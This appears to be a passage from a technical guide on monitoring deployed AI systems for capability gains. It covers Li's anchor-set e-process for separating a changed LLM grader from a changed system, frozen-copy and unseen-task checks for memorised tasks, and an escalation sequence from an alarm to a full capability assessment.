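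### Human-labelled anchors

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a test to tell whether the grader or the system has changed. The study covers AI products whose answers are graded by a language model. Its main monitor is designed to detect falls in quality, so an operator watching for new capabilities would have to reverse it to detect rises.

The method uses an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers with human scores that never change. At regular intervals, the current grader rescores one anchor answer, chosen at random. If the grader's score is y and the human score is h, both between 0 and 1, Li calculates

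g = (y − h + 1) / 2

g equals 0.5 when the two scores agree. The baseline, g₀, is the average of g over the whole anchor set for the original grader. It doesn't have to be 0.5, because a slightly harsh grader causes no false alarms if its harshness stays constant.

A second e-process, separate from the one that monitors the system, then tests whether g has moved away from g₀. Each rescored answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(g − g₀) in a bet that the grader has become more lenient, and by 1 + λ(g₀ − g) in a bet that it has become stricter. Li places both bets on each of up to five scoring criteria, such as correctness and coherence. With ten bets and a 10% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the wealth of one bet has to reach 10/0.1 = 100 to raise an alarm. A change in the system can't affect these bets, because the anchor answers stay the same.

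A changed grader also affects the system's scores, so the system alarm may come first. Li therefore uses a guard window of W items:

- If neither e-process raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is that the grader has changed. The same applies if only the anchor alarm occurs.
- If the system alarm comes and the anchors raise no alarm within W items, the verdict is that the system has changed.

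Li tested the rule on assistant answers and on summaries, both with human ratings. Each stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. Li repeated each test 60 times. In the main set-up, the grader rescored one of 200 anchor answers at every fifth item.

The first real grader change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchors triggered an alarm in all 60 repetitions on the assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. Detection took about 500 items, or 100 rescored anchors. With only 50 anchor answers and one rescored every 20 items, the detection rate fell to 7%. The rule never attributed this change to the system, but the main monitor responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient grader was unlikely to trigger it.

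The second change was a harder test. Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to give the top score only to flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on the assistant answers and 0.23 on the summaries, enough to trigger system alarms. Half of the 120 repetitions on each dataset also included a real fall in quality.

| Guard window | Grader change attributed to the system, assistant answers | Grader change attributed to the system, summaries |
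|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The rule did better on the summaries because the larger shift triggered the anchor alarm sooner. Li concludes that the anchors have to keep up with the main monitor. In a test with an artificial shift of 0.25 and the smaller anchor set, the rule attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 repetitions in which only the grader had changed.

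Li also gave the same anchor scores to two conventional tests. One was a z-test repeated at the 5% level after every new score, which Li describes as the usual industry practice. The other was a Page–Hinkley test with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams. The first figure in each cell is for assistant answers and the second for summaries:

| Test | False alarm when nothing changed | Detected the lenient grader | Detected the strict grader |
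|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| Anchor e-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

On the assistant answers, the z-test raised its alarm before the change in 16 of 60 repetitions. The table doesn't count these early alarms as detections, which probably also explains why the e-process has 97% instead of 100%. On the same answers, Page–Hinkley detected the lenient grader no more often than it gave false alarms.

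When the system and the grader both change, the rule's intended verdict is that the grader has changed. Li reasons that a changed grader makes the system alarm unreliable. This is the rule's main weakness for capability monitoring, because an operator who followed the verdict could dismiss a real gain that coincided with a grader update. To check for such a gain, the operator can use a single grader to rescore saved answers from before and after the suspected change. If the newer answers still score higher, the grader doesn't explain the whole rise.

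The operator can also rescore the whole anchor set with the current grader right away, without waiting for the guard window to end. At Li's price of $0.00156 per grading call, 200 short answers cost about 31 cents. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring the same 20 essays with both grader versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

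If the anchor answers are all weak ones from the current system, they can't show how a new grader scores strong answers. The newer Gemma model was more lenient on the kind of answers a more capable system would give. The anchor set should therefore include answers better than any the system can currently produce. Li adds that pooling anchors across topics delays detection of a change in how the grader scores one topic, and that the human scores need renewing if standards change.

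### Frozen copies and unseen tasks

Rescoring old answers only tests the grader. Together with two further checks, it separates the main causes of a higher score:

| Cause | Old answers, rescored | Frozen copy, rerun | Live system on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain in capability | Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher |
| More lenient grader | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Looser limits or a repaired server | Unchanged | Higher | Higher |
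| Remembered or leaked tasks | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The operator runs the copy saved at the last full assessment alongside the live system, with the same tasks, software, servers and grader. If the copy's score has risen too, something outside the system has changed. Subtracting the copy's score from the live system's removes any effect that moves both equally. For the mixed probe set, running each version ten times reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 6.1 points to 1.9.

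This check can't rule out that the system remembered the tasks, because the frozen copy hasn't learned them. It also can't fully remove an effect that is larger for one version than the other. For example, a higher memory limit mainly helps a version that uses methods that need a lot of memory.

Testing on unseen tasks can show whether a higher score comes from remembered answers, but the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. Running the frozen copy on both sets measures the difference. Suppose the frozen copy passes 20% of the old tasks and 23% of the new ones, while the live system passes 30% of the old ones. If the live system passes about 33% of the new tasks, it has improved by 10 points on tasks it has never seen. If it passes about 23%, the rise on the old tasks probably comes from remembered answers. With four attempts per task, the measured gain on the new tasks has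 a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart. The new tasks need to be kept out of the ordinary service, or they may not stay unseen.

Rotating the tasks slows leaks. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes a common method that stops any question from reaching more than a set share of test takers, such as 20%. A probe could do the same by drawing 50 tasks a day from a pool of 250. In the mixed example, drawing the tasks at random would raise the standard deviation of a score from 4.3 to about 5.4 points. The operator can avoid this increase by drawing the same number of hard, medium and easy tasks each day.

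The operator can also replace ten tasks a month and keep the other 40 as a linking subset. The scores on those 40 show how much the system has changed, which lets the operator estimate how difficult the new tasks are. But the linking tasks are the most exposed. If they leak, the operator will mistake the higher scores for progress and overestimate the difficulty of the new tasks. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using unseen questions as the reference.

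Testing a sealed copy keeps the live system from learning the probe's tasks. The operator copies the live system to an isolated machine, keeps the probe traffic out of the training data and restores the original memory after each run. Another run with the memory emptied shows whether a gain depends on memory. That run isn't enough by itself, because the gain SimplEvo made through its stored notes would disappear without them. A sealed copy can't rule out tasks that leaked in other ways, such as publication, and it doesn't reveal faults in the live service. An outside evaluator usually can't make a sealed copy and has to rely on unseen tasks.

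### When a stricter grader hides a real gain

The capability can also change while the score does not, and then no alarm prompts an investigation. If the true pass rate rises from 20% to 30% but a new grader rejects one correct answer in three, the score stays at 20% and the CUSUM cannot detect the improvement.

In Sunkavalli's results, with a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed by their human scores but failed under one strict grader. Correcting that grader's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the share to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. A grader like the newer Mistral model can also hide a gain by giving almost every answer the same score.

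The operator should therefore rescore the anchors on a regular schedule and test for shifts in both directions, even when the probe has raised no alarm. If the grader has become stricter, the operator can use one grader to rescore all the answers saved since the last full assessment, then rerun the CUSUM on the new scores. Keeping the old grader is simpler, but it may become inaccessible, as one of Sunkavalli's 12 graders did during the study. Tighter time limits and server faults can also hide a gain. Regular runs of the frozen copy will reveal these problems if they lower its score enough.

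### From an alarm to a full assessment

After an alarm, the operator can work through the checks in roughly increasing order of cost:

1. **Check the logs and rerun the probe set.** The logs may show a new grader, changed limits or garbled answers. The rerun should use fresh attempts, because the scores that triggered the alarm are likely to be unusually high. With four independent attempts per task, a cut-off of 25% confuses a 20% system with a 30% one less than 2% of the time in either direction. A rerun can rule out a lucky score, but not a lasting change in the grader or set-up.
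2. **Rescore old answers.** The current grader rescores the anchor set and the saved baseline answers.
3. **Run the frozen copy beside the live system.** Both need the same set-up and several attempts per task.
4. **Give both versions unseen tasks.** A sealed copy of the live system keeps these tasks out of its memory and training data.
5. **Run the full assessment** if a gain remains, or if the checks haven't explained the alarm by a deadline set in advance.

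For a capability that could cause serious harm, the operator should schedule the full assessment as soon as the alarm comes and cancel it only if the checks explain the whole rise. If a more lenient grader accounts for 4 points of a 10-point rise, the other 6 still need an explanation.
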